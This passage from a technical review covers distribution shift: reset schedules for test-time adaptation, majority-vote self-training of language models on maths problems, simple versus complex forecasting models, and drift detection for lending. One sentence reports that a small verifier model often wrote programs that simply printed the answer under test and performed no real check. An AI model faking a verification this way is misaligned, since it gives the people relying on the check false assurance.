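This test was short compared with the CCC streams. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) ran ranked entropy minimisation on those longer streams in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, and it clearly beat the unadapted model at the easy and medium levels. On the hard streams, its accuracy averaged 11.0%, against 14.8% for the unadapted model, and varied widely between runs. The method seems to make collapse less likely without ruling it out.

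*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) keeps the resets but changes their timing. It tracks the entropy of the model's predictions and resets the model when the entropy moves more than 2.5 standard deviations from its recent average. On medium CCC streams of a million images, this scored 44.2%, against 41.6% for RDumb's fixed schedule. A version that resets on changes in the predicted classes scored 43.8%. The entropy version gained almost 6 points when the corruption changed fastest, but only half a point when it changed slowest. The study is small, and Mishra picked the best of three thresholds on the same benchmark, though the worst still scored 42.8%.

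A reset also erases anything useful the model has learned. Lim and colleagues measured this loss by showing a model the same four corruptions 20 times. With RDumb's resets, its accuracy was 35.6% on the first pass and 35.8% on the last, so the model gained almost nothing from having seen the corruptions before. Accuracy rose from 35.3% to 38.0% without any resets, and from 35.7% to 43.0% with Lim and colleagues' own method, which resets only part of the network.

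Their method resets the model when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. It restores the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to start, and restores more of them when the concentration is worse. It also pulls parameters that mattered earlier back towards their accumulated values. On the hard CCC streams, the adaptation method they started from had an accuracy of 12.5% without resets, 15.4% with RDumb's resets and 22.2% with theirs. In one version of the test, restoring every layer at each reset lowered accuracy from 21.4% to 16.0%.

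Mishra had less success with partial resets, which move all the weights part of the way back to their original values. They scored about 41.7%, no better than a fixed schedule. The two results are compatible if the damage is concentrated in certain layers, because moving every layer part of the way back would leave some of that damage in place and erase useful changes in the other layers.

Predictions might instead be concentrated because most of the incoming images show the same thing. Lim and colleagues found that unnecessary resets did little harm and sometimes helped. That may depend on the benchmark, because the correct label for each image never changes in CCC, so the original model is always a reasonable one to restore. After a lasting concept shift, a reset would restore an outdated model.

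### Majority votes in language models

Language models can also train on their own answers. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each maths problem 64 times and used the most common answer as the pseudo-label. Answers that match the pseudo-label get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the process then repeats with the updated model's answers.

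Models can improve a lot by training on their own predictions. Without seeing any true answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the easier MATH-500, close to the result of training on the true answers. Training on one benchmark also improved scores on others, so the model was not just settling on particular answers. But its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

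Some of the improvement may come from something other than better reasoning. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a smaller model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens (pieces of words) to 624, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish its answers properly. The model may also have seen the problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could answer about 20% of MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of their text. Other model families also improved, though usually by less.

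The method depends on the majority being right. Suppose a wrong answer starts with 45% of the votes and the right one with 35%, and the rest are scattered. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5, the shares change as follows:

| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer | Others | Chance that the right answer outpolls the wrong one in 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
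| Start | 45% | 35% | 20% | about 17% |
| 1 | 55% | 29% | 16% | below 1% |
| 2 | 65% | 22% | 13% | below 0.01% |
| 3 | 73% | 17% | 10% | below 0.01% |

At the start, the right answer could still win a vote by luck and be rewarded. After one round, that is unlikely. By the tenth round, the wrong answer would have about 98% of the votes. If the right answer starts ahead, the same process increases its share of the votes instead.

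Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give figures that show how often the majority is wrong for a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B:

| Benchmark | Single answer correct | Majority of 16 wrong | Correct after TTRL | Correct after TTRL with verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 32.7% | 35.0% | 73.0% | 74.6% |
| AMC | 28.6% | 50.6% | 48.9% | 50.9% |
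| AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 80.8% | 15.8% | 20.8% |

The original model's majority vote was wrong on about a third of the easiest set and four fifths of the hardest. TTRL still raised the average score on all three sets. Zuo and colleagues report that trained models can do much better than that majority vote, but in these figures they did so only on MATH-500.

"Test-Time Reinforcement Learning" attributes the gains on hard problems partly to a "lucky hit". In its AIME run with the 7B model, the pseudo-label was right on only 37% of problems at first, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match the wrong label and correctly received no reward. The 92% figure makes the training signal look better than it is, because when the label is wrong, every positive reward on that problem goes to a wrong answer, however many of the zero rewards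 are correct.

Several proposed fixes use more information from the vote than which answer won. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority label discards all other information in the samples, including a correct answer that came second. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) uses negative labels to rule answers out and rewards an answer only when the consensus is strong, since a weak one can amplify noise. A wrong answer with a strong consensus would still meet that requirement.

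### How correct answers disappear

A model's average score can rise while it loses answers it used to get right. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems as three models trained. They classified 21.6% of problems as degraded and only 0.7% as newly learned. Much of the improvement came from problems where the majority answer was already right and training made the models give that answer more consistently.

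The damage depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, 53.8% of problems degraded for Llama-3.2-3B, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, whose majority answer was usually right from the start. Among the Llama problems that ended up degraded or were always wrong, the right answer received about 58% of votes early in training and almost none by the final third. Lin and colleagues call the period before this drop the "extinction window".

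The Llama figure probably overstates the usual damage. The model's overall accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so it must have averaged at least about 11% on the degraded problems, even if it reached 100% on all the others. Zuo and colleagues raised the same model's accuracy much further, to 61.6%, which suggests that training went unusually badly in Lin and colleagues' run.

Their warning signal is the share of problems whose majority answer has changed since the previous step, which can be measured without knowing the true answers. This flip rate rises while the vote is split between answers and collapses once one answer dominates, before accuracy visibly falls. Lin and colleagues used it to reduce rewards while the vote is unstable, to give a small reward to strong minority answers, and to skip many updates on problems where a contested vote has settled. The average score over four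 benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. But a low flip rate doesn't show whether the vote has settled on the right answer or a wrong one.

### Checking answers from outside

Liao and colleagues add evidence from outside the vote. A second language model turns each solution into a short Python program, runs it and checks whether the result matches the solution's answer. In their best setting, an answer that passes counts as five votes.

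In the example above, 64 samples would give about 29 votes for the wrong answer and 22 for the right one. Suppose the check passes 11 of the samples with the right answer and 3 with the wrong one, and each sample that passes counts as five votes. The right answer then has 11 × 5 + 11 = 66 votes and the wrong one has 3 × 5 + 26 = 41, so the label is now correct.

Verification improved on plain TTRL in all 15 main comparisons, but usually by only a few points. On AIME, the 5-point gain is one and a half problems out of 30. Verification changed the majority label on only 5.4% of AIME problems, so it must have left most of the wrong majorities unchanged. Many of these problems are probably too hard for the checking model as well.

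The benefit was much larger where an exact check was available. On logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, the original model scored 52.1%. Plain TTRL lowered this to 48.6%, while TTRL with a logic solver raised it to 78.5%.

A poor verifier can lead to worse results than no verifier. When Liao and colleagues used a very small model as the verifier, the average score fell from 15.7% to 14.3%. The small model often skipped the calculation and wrote a program that printed the answer it was supposed to test. In those cases, its approval gave the first model's answer extra votes without adding outside evidence.

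### Why more samples do not help

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show why taking more samples only partly solves the problem of unreliable votes. A vote can be wrong because the sample was unlucky, or because the model's most likely answer is itself wrong. More samples reduce the first kind of error but not the second, which they call population-majority bias.

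For a question with two possible answers, let the model give the right one with probability ½ − γ. With m samples, the probability that the majority is wrong is at least

1 − exp(−2mγ²)

If the right answer has a probability of 40%, γ is 0.1, and the majority is wrong at least 47% of the time with 32 samples, 72% with 64, and more than 99.99% with 500. Extra samples make the vote more stable, but in this case they also make it more likely to be wrong.

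They argue that this bias generally cannot be identified without external supervision. Suppose a model answers "12" in 70% of samples and "15" in the rest. The samples would look the same whichever answer was true, just as the lender's old loans and new applications looked the same whether or not default rates had changed. A calculation, a known correct answer or, for a lender, actual repayments can provide the missing information.

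Their own method therefore targets only the first kind of error, by making smaller updates when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. They also found less damage than Lin and colleagues did. At the end of a MATH-500 run, Llama-3.2-3B still solved about 90% of the problems that its first majority votes had got right.

On harder problems, training made a model more confident while it stayed wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B started with 0.8% accuracy on AIME 2025. As it trained on those problems, agreement among its answers rose towards 100%, but the majority answers remained almost entirely wrong and accuracy fell to zero.

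## Simple and complex models compared after a shift

Evidence from credit modeling gives only mixed support to the common view that simple models cope better with change. Loss models without economic variables did better than models with them in the pandemic but worse in the Great Recession. Boosted trees trained only on pandemic data lost more ranking ability than logistic regression did. Comparisons from other fields are also divided, partly because "simple" can mean different things.

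### Hand's argument

Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that sophisticated classifiers gain much less in practice than they appear to gain in tests. His first point is that simple methods already capture most of the predictable pattern. Suppose each of d inputs has a correlation of τ with the outcome and r with every other input. Together they explain this share of the variation in the outcome:

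dτ² / (1 + (d − 1)r)

If two inputs each have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, the first explains 25% of the outcome's variance. If the inputs have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, adding the second explains only 1.3 percentage points more, because it mostly repeats the first.

Hand found a similar pattern in ten randomly selected datasets. He compared the best published result on each with linear discriminant analysis, an old method that separates classes using a weighted sum of the inputs. On the Segmentation dataset, always choosing the most common class gave an error rate of 76%. The linear method cut this to 8.3% and the best method to 1.4%, so the linear method achieved 91% of the best method's improvement. The lowest share across the ten datasets was 85%.

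Hand's second point is that future cases often come from a different distribution than the training data. A sophisticated method gets its extra accuracy from finer details of that data, and he expects these to change sooner than the broad features that a simple method uses. Lenders' customers, for example, change with advertising, competition and the economy.

He tested this on unsecured two-year loans that a large British bank made between 1993 and 1997. He fitted the linear method and a decision tree to 2,500 of the first 5,000 customers, then applied both to other customers up to the 60,000th. The tree's errors were less costly at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. That was about when the bank could first have used either model, because it had to wait two years to learn which of the first 5,000 customers would repay. The bank would therefore have missed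 most of the period when the tree was clearly better.

This comparison illustrates well how a model can lose its advantage when feedback is slow. It is weaker evidence that simple models are safer, because the tree's lead faded but the linear method did not clearly overtake it. It is also only one comparison, on one bank's loans.

### The published replies

In *Comment*, one of four replies the journal printed with the article, Friedman (2006) interpreted the ten datasets differently. On six of them, the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best method, and on Segmentation it made nearly six times as many. If a machine that reads postcodes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail.

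Friedman's more important objection was that developers who expect drift can make most modern methods as simple as they like. These methods have a setting for *regularisation*, which limits how closely the model fits its training data. At its strongest, regularisation makes the model give the same prediction for everyone. Friedman saw no reason to expect the fixed amount of simplicity in an older method to be right. He also warned that when the population is changing, developers who choose the setting by testing on held-out data will use too little regularisation, so they should use more.

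In *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand agreed with this advice but doubted that it settled the matter. A developer who can't tell how much regularisation is needed has no reason to expect the modern method to perform better. He wrote that "simple is better" when a problem has features that the developer is unaware of. Neither of them tested this claim systematically, so their remaining disagreement is mostly about the best default for someone who doesn't know what will change.

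In *Comment*, Stine (2006) hoped for more real cases in which complex models failed. Hand replied that any such case would invite someone to build a still more elaborate model to handle that particular drift. Stine's own example was a model that helped a company choose job applicants. Finding out which employees had succeeded took two years, and by then the economy and the applicants had changed. The company had also rearranged its application form to emphasise the questions the model used, which probably changed what the answers measured. Stine doubted that any model, simple or complex, would have worked.

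The claim that early steps bring the largest gains also has exceptions. Stine constructed four inputs that, added to a regression one at a time, raise the share of variation explained to 3%, 11%, 24% and 100%. In *Elaboration on Two Points*, Holte (2006) largely agreed with Hand and gave results for very small decision trees on 15 datasets. A second level of splits usually added less accuracy than the first, but it added more on four of the datasets.

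Holte also pointed out that if only the frequency of each class and the costs of errors are uncertain, an analyst can plot each classifier's expected cost for every combination of the two. On a Japanese credit dataset, a one-level tree had a lower expected cost for some combinations and a larger tree did for others. Such a plot covers label shift, but not changes in what the members of each class look like.

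Gayler, who worked in credit scoring, wrote in *Comment* (2006) that practice in the industry supports Hand's view. The oldest data behind a new score are commonly three years old when the lender starts to use it, and the score may stay in use for another three years or more. Credit modellers believe that the separate effects of inputs are more stable than their interactions, so they prefer models with few interactions. Gayler suggested a compromise in which a linear model makes the main prediction and a tree corrects its errors. This should limit the damage from drift if the tree's corrections are small.

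### When the mean of a series shifts

Economic forecasters have a more precise explanation for why a crude method can outperform a complex one. In the 1990s, the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry showed that a standard class of models makes systematic errors after an abrupt change in a series' long-run mean. Hendry (2011) derives the general result in *New Approaches in Economic Forecasting*, and a simple case follows.

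Suppose a series x tends to return to its mean, θ:

xₜ = θ + ρ(xₜ₋₁ − θ) + εₜ

The persistence, ρ, is the fraction of a deviation from the mean that remains one period later, and ε is noise with a standard deviation of σ. A forecaster has a model with exactly the right θ and ρ. The mean then jumps by δ, and the forecaster keeps using the old model:

Outcome: θ + δ + ρ(xₜ₋₁ − θ − δ) + εₜ

Forecast: θ + ρ(xₜ₋₁ − θ)

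Error: (1 − ρ)δ + εₜ

The model pulls every forecast towards the old mean, so the bias of (1 − ρ)δ never goes away. The mean squared error is (1 − ρ)²δ² + σ².

The naive forecast is that the next value will equal the last one. Its error is

(1 − ρ)(θ + δ − xₜ₋₁) + εₜ

Once the series has settled around its new mean, the term in the first brackets with θ averages zero. Its variance is the ordinary variance of the series, σ²/(1 − ρ²), so the mean squared error is

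σ² + (1 − ρ)² × σ²/(1 − ρ²) = 2σ²/(1 + ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, σ = 1 and a jump of 4, the old model's mean squared error is 0.25 × 16 + 1 = 5, while the naive forecast's is 2/1.5 = 1.33. Setting the two formulas equal shows that the naive forecast has the lower error when the jump exceeds σ/√(1 − ρ²), the standard deviation of the series, which is 1.15 here. After a smaller jump, the old model is still more accurate even though its mean is wrong.

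Hendry also describes a compromise that keeps the model's estimate of ρ but drops its mean. This "differenced" model forecasts that the next change in the series will be ρ times the last change. This gives the same forecast as adding the old model's latest error to its next forecast, a common correction among economic forecasters.

| Period | Old model | Naive forecast | Differenced model |
|---|---|---|---|
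| Before the jump | 1.00 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| First after the jump | 5.00 | 5.33 | 6.00 |
| Second | 5.00 | 2.33 | 2.00 |
| Third | 5.00 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| Once settled | 5.00 | 1.33 | 2.00 |

*Mean squared error with ρ = 0.5, σ = 1 and a jump of 4.*

None of the methods predicts the jump, and the two that adapt are less accurate when there is no shift. A model with the correct new mean would have an error of 1, so the naive forecast can be improved on. The naive forecast is equivalent to estimating the mean from a single observation. With an estimate from the last ten observations, the error would settle lower, at about 1.09, but recovery would take around ten periods. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, notes that naive forecasts are often difficult to beat after a break, but that models with smoothed estimates of the mean can beat them.

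Hendry's simulations show that changes may do little harm if they leave the long-run mean the same. When he cut ρ from 0.8 to 0.4 in a series whose mean stayed at zero, the forecasts barely suffered. When the same cut lowered the long-run mean from 50 to 17, the errors were large and persistent, even for a model that had been exactly right before. Leaving out a relevant variable made the forecasts less precise but did not produce systematic errors while the mean stayed the same. In this setting, forecasts fail because the model's mean is outdated, not because it has too many parameters.

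Hendry's example of British economic growth also fits this explanation. The standard model had only three coefficients, and its forecasts for the first five periods from 2008 had a typical error of 0.122, compared with 0.062 for the differenced version. Before the crisis, the differenced version had fitted the data less closely, with a typical error of 0.021 against 0.013. Both models were small, so they differed in how they adapted, not in complexity. Standard models forecast British unemployment well from 2009 to 2014, and differencing brought no benefit, because the mean of the series did not shift much.

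A correction that depends on old patterns can also fail. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) simulates a correction to averaged forecasts that works only if the series are persistent enough. When persistence fell sharply halfway through, the correction still reduced squared error by about a quarter over the whole period. After the break, however, a fixed correction increased squared error by 11%, and one estimated from past data increased it by 21%.

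### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate the current share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Google's engineers selected 45 search queries from 50 million and fitted them to official figures for 2003–07. In tests on 2007–08, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

Google Flu Trends missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak. Google then expanded it to about 160 search queries, but it overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than 50%. Google revised it twice more before closing it in 2015.

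In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) compared Google's estimates for 2007–15 with a rule that uses one data point. The rule predicts that this week's share will equal the latest official figure.

| Method | Average error, final figures | Average error, first-release figures |
|---|---|---|
| Latest official figure | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Regression on the latest figure, refitted weekly | about 0.20 | 0.24 |
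| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Figure from a year earlier | 0.73 | not given |

*Percentage points of all doctor visits.*

Officials revise the figures after first publishing them, so the last column is closer to what a forecaster would have experienced, although it omits some weeks outside the flu season. In that column, the one-point rule still clearly beats Google Flu Trends, but the regression does slightly better than the rule.

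The last row shows that having few parameters was not enough to make a rule accurate. Using the figure from a year earlier is as simple as using last week's, since neither rule has any parameters to estimate. Yet the year-old figure had almost twice the error of Google's system, because flu seasons differ greatly from one another. Last week's figure did well because it was recent.

The simple model also had information that Google's system did not use, so the comparison is a poor test of complexity alone. The search data did have some value. When researchers combined Google's estimates with earlier official reports and kept recalibrating the result, the average error was about half that of Google's estimates and a quarter below that of a model using the reports alone. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) describes a model that combines recent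 and seasonal flu figures with search terms, whose weights it keeps updating. This model was more accurate than all earlier trackers based on Google searches. It used an average of 14 search terms a week, compared with 45 in Google's original system, because many terms added little once the model included recent flu figures.

Google's estimates depended on the relationship between searches and flu staying the same from year to year. Katsikopoulos and colleagues suggest that news coverage led people without symptoms to search for flu. Google also kept changing its search engine, for example by recommending related searches, and these changes probably altered the data.

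Similar rules have done well in marketing. Katsikopoulos and colleagues describe an earlier test of a "hiatus" rule, which predicts that customers will return only if they have bought something within the past few months. With a nine-month cut-off chosen by managers, the rule had error rates of 23% for an airline and 17% for a clothing company, compared with 27% and 25% for a statistical model fitted to past purchases. The two methods tied for an online music shop. The hiatus rule also relies on recent behaviour, so these results don't separate the benefit of simplicity from the benefit of recent data.

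### Hospital models over nine years

In one medical comparison, the more flexible models deteriorated less over time. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) fitted seven models to admissions at American veterans' hospitals in 2003. They then used the models, without updating them, to predict kidney injury in patients admitted over the next nine years.

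All seven models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but they overestimated risk. This error grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and fairly stable in the random forest and the neural network. A hospital that chose logistic regression for its simplicity would have ended up with less accurate probabilities.

A covariate shift might explain this result if the flexible models had learned more accurately how patients' characteristics relate to their risk. But the comparison covers one outcome in one hospital system, and a sudden change in treatment might have affected the models differently.

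### Accuracy on familiar and shifted data

Larger comparisons mostly find that models that score better on familiar data also score better on shifted data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested a wide range of models, mainly on images. When they plotted each model's accuracy on familiar images against its accuracy on shifted ones, the points usually lay close to a line.

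This pattern can hold even when accuracy falls sharply. If one model's accuracy falls from 95% to 80% and another's from 90% to 70%, the first is still the better choice. The pattern was weaker for some artificial distortions and for tissue images from new hospitals. It also applies only to accuracy. Models can rank quite differently on calibration, as they did on the cloud-covered satellite images.

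Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt (2023) found a similar trend in tabular data across the 15 prediction tasks in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. Methods designed to be robust sometimes lost less accuracy under the shift, but they tended to be less accurate before it. A small drop in performance is therefore a poor reason to choose a model. For example, a model that gives every borrower the same credit score has an AUC of 0.5 before and after any shift.

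The kind of shift also matters. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, which introduced the WhyShift benchmark, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 86,000 model configurations on five tabular datasets. They found that the most common shifts were changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and that when these changes were strong, accuracy on old data was a less reliable guide to accuracy on new data. This partly supports Hand's concern, since lenders have most to fear from such changes. But it doesn't show that simpler models will usually perform better after a shift.

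### Tabular foundation models

Since these benchmarks appeared, researchers have developed foundation models for tables, which are networks pretrained on many tables. For each new task, the user supplies a table of cases with known outcomes, and the network uses them as examples to predict new cases without being retrained.

Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of these models on three TableShift tasks. They measured AUC on familiar cases and on a group left out of the examples:

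- home-equity loans, where the frequency of the outcome changed
- blood lead levels in children, where household poverty changed
- voter turnout, where the shifted cases came from the American South

Average AUC losses ranged from 0.003 for turnout to 0.060 for blood lead. Models that scored higher on familiar cases again tended to score higher on shifted ones, but this pattern was weaker in the home-equity task. There, the models' AUCs ranged only from 0.70 to 0.74 on familiar cases and differed more on shifted ones. Two versions of a model called TabICL scored highest on the shifted cases despite middling scores on familiar ones. The task had only 278 familiar test cases, so small differences between the models may be due to chance.

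Loza and colleagues conclude that pretraining gives these models no inherent robustness to distribution shift. Their experiment can't show whether simpler models are more robust, because it included neither logistic regression nor boosted trees. *When to Trust a PFN*, a broader study also from 2026, tests two recent foundation models on 14 shifted datasets, where the loss of accuracy ranges from negligible to catastrophic.

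These models could in principle adapt quickly, since a user can replace old examples with new ones without retraining. Choosing good examples is hard, though. *TabDivER* (2026) reports that on industrial data split by date, a search for the past cases most similar to a new one often returns outdated cases, whose inputs match but whose outcomes follow a pattern that no longer holds. Choosing a more varied set helped TabPFN-v2, which can use only relatively few examples, but it can hurt models that already select examples well.

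### Four meanings of simplicity

A model can be simple because it has few parameters or because it uses few inputs whose meaning might change. People also credit simple models with adapting quickly and making predictions with modest confidence. These four properties often occur together, as in the one-point flu rule, but a model can have any of them without the others.

The case for preferring **few parameters** under shift is weak. Hand's tree lost its lead over the linear method but did not clearly do worse, and the hospital study and most of the benchmarks favour more flexible or more accurate models. The failed forecast of British growth came from a model with three coefficients. Having fewer parameters helps when there is too little data to estimate many, but that is also true without a shift, and heavier regularisation can give a complex model the same protection.

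The evidence for **few fragile inputs** is better, although it comes from individual cases. Google's system failed partly because searches no longer indicated what they had before. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, at an American online retailer. The retailer trained its models on customers from before a "buy one, get two free" promotion and used them on customers who arrived afterwards. Before the promotion, customers who received large discounts by email were more likely to stop buying, but afterwards they were less likely to.

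AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.676 for a neural network and from 0.736 to 0.686 for boosted trees. Duan and colleagues did not test a simpler model, but a one-line rule based on email discounts would have predicted the wrong direction. It is hard to know which inputs to leave out. No one could have told from the retailer's old data that the discount variable was fragile, because the company had never offered a discount above 20%.

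Fast adaptation has the most support, from both the mathematics and the flu comparisons. In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues discuss the economist Jennifer Castle's argument that forecasters should ask which models are adaptable, and that complex models are sometimes more adaptable than simple ones. The ARGO flu model, for example, was more complex than a one-point rule but kept adjusting to recent data.

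However, adaptation requires prompt, reliable data on outcomes. Flu forecasters get a new official figure every week, while a lender may wait a year or two to learn whether a loan was good. Adapting quickly can also do harm when a change is brief. After a one-period spike, the naive forecast predicts another spike. Similarly, some mortgage models carried the recorded defaults of 2020 into their forecasts for 2021.

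**Modest confidence** is hardest to judge, because most of these comparisons measured errors or rankings rather than stated uncertainty. The jumping series shows why it could matter. Before the jump, the old model's 95% interval extends 1.96 either side of its forecast. Afterwards, the forecast has a bias of 2, and the same interval contains the outcome only 48% of the time. A naive forecaster who had measured their own past errors would use a wider interval of 2.26 either side, which would again contain the outcome 95% of the time once the series settled. Widening the old model's interval to 2.26 would raise its coverage only to about 60%, so the naive forecast's calibration also depends on its adapting to the jump.

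Simpler models do not automatically make less confident predictions. In the hospital study, the regression models overstated risk more than the neural network did. Methods designed to represent uncertainty can have other weaknesses. Bayesian networks, for example, lost more accuracy than ordinary networks on pixelated images. The one-point flu rule gives no interval, so a user would have to judge from its past errors how far to trust it.

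## Detecting a regime change

A lender knows an applicant's card use on the day of the application but may wait up to two years to learn whether the loan was good, so monitoring inputs can raise an alarm within days of a change, while monitoring outcomes may take a year or more to do so.

### The population stability index

Lenders commonly monitor inputs with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts old and new applicants into the same groups and compares each group's old share, pᵢ, with its new share, qᵢ:

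PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

When the lender's mix moves from 80/20 to 50/50, the index is 0.141 + 0.275 = 0.42, well above the usual alarm level of 0.25. When only the default rates change, to 1% and 4%, the index is zero because the mix of applicants does not change. In the label shift, where defaults double, the share of high-use borrowers rises only from 20% to 21.3%, so the index is about 0.001.

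The index would therefore trigger an alarm for the covariate shift, which left both of the lender's forecasts right, but not for either of the shifts that made them wrong.

### What inputs cannot reveal

A better index would not solve this problem, because the lender's old loans and new applications can be identical in two worlds with different default rates. Nobody can identify a concept shift from those data without a further assumption. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) cites several theorems to this effect, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) also calls the task impossible without one.

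The right assumption can help a lot. If the lender knows that a label shift has occurred, it can work out the new default rate, d, from the share of applicants with high card use:

share with high use = 0.556 × d + 0.187 × (1 − d)

A share of 21.3% gives d = 7.2%, which is correct. But if the lender makes the same assumption after the covariate shift, a share of 50% gives a default rate of 85%, although the true rate is 6%. In less extreme cases, the wrong estimate could look plausible.

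In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) show how much this limit matters in practice. They shuffled seven real datasets to remove existing changes, inserted their own and compared 14 detectors. In one test they rearranged the input columns, and in another they relabelled all cases of one class while leaving the inputs unchanged.

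| Detector | What it monitors | Average rank, inputs rearranged | Average rank, one class relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD(X) | Inputs | 1.0 | 13.1 |
| SEED | Prediction errors | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| STEPD | Prediction errors | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| CUSUM | Prediction errors | 11.9 | 9.2 |

*Abrupt changes; 1 is the best rank and 14 the worst.*

ABCD(X) was the best at detecting changed inputs and one of the worst at detecting changed labels. Cerqueira and colleagues gave the error-monitoring detectors the true label immediately after each prediction, an advantage that a lender lacks.

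### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test checks whether the difference between old and new inputs is larger than chance would explain. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common choice for a single numerical input. The analyst plots the share of cases below each value for the old data and for the new, then finds the largest vertical gap between the two curves. The test gives the probability of a gap at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution.

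With many inputs, some tests will give a false alarm by chance. If a lender tests 20 unrelated inputs at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so the lender would test each input at 0.25%.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, made an influential early comparison of such tests on images. An image has too many pixels to test one by one, so they tried several ways of reducing each image to a short list of numbers before applying two-sample tests. The best method overall used the outputs of a classifier already trained on the old images. They trained a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. If this classifier does better than chance on held-out images, the inputs have changed, and the images it most confidently calls new show what the change looks like.

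Testing inputs one at a time can miss a change in how they relate to one another. Mougan and colleagues simulated two inputs whose correlation rose from 0 to 0.2 while each input's own distribution stayed the same. With 50,000 samples from each period, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the two inputs missed the change, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60. Tests on each input's contribution to the model's predictions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. Testing contributions also avoids alarms about inputs that the model ignores. But contributions depend only on the inputs and the model, so a pure concept shift leaves them unchanged.

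Large samples create the opposite problem. Among 100,000 applicants, a rise in high card use from 20% to 20.3% is statistically significant at the 5% level, though it would hardly affect the lender's losses.

### The cumulative-sum chart

Once outcomes arrive, the lender can look for a lasting change in them. The statistician E. S. Page introduced a standard method, the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, in 1954. Consider again the series whose mean jumps from 0 to 1, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The chart keeps a running total, S, which can't fall below zero:

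Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 0.5)

Before the jump, the average step is −0.5, so the total keeps returning to zero. Afterwards the average step is +0.5 and the total climbs. The analyst raises an alarm when it passes a threshold, h. A standard approximation gives these results:

| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 |
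| 8 | 19,100 | 16.3 |

*Numbers of observations.*

Raising the threshold by 1 adds only about two observations to the detection delay but makes false alarms nearly three times as rare. Even with the highest threshold, the chart detects the jump after about 16 observations, while the fixed-mean learner needed 249,000 to recover.

For the lender, the wait for outcomes matters more than the chart's own delay. Suppose 1,000 low-use loans reach their twelve-month mark every month. At a default rate of 2%, chance alone gives the monthly figure a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points, so a rise of one standard deviation would take the rate to about 2.4%. With a threshold of 5, the alarm would come about ten months after the first affected loans reached twelve months, or almost two years after the lender made them. If the rate rose to 5%, the first monthly figure would usually trigger the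 alarm, but that would still be a year after the lender made the loans.

A lender with many segments also needs a higher threshold. With 50 independent charts and a threshold of 3, it would get a false alarm about every two and a half months. A threshold of 8 would cut this to about one every 32 years.

This chart detects only increases. Most drift detectors have the same limitation because they are built to detect a rise in a model's errors. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark*, defend this choice by arguing that only a decline in performance calls for action. But the lender's concept shift called for action even though it lowered the average error, because it made the forecasts wrong. A detector of rising errors would have missed it, and could have missed the fall in defaults in 2020 for the same reason. It is safer for a lender to monitor the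 gap between forecast and actual defaults, with one chart for increases and another for decreases.

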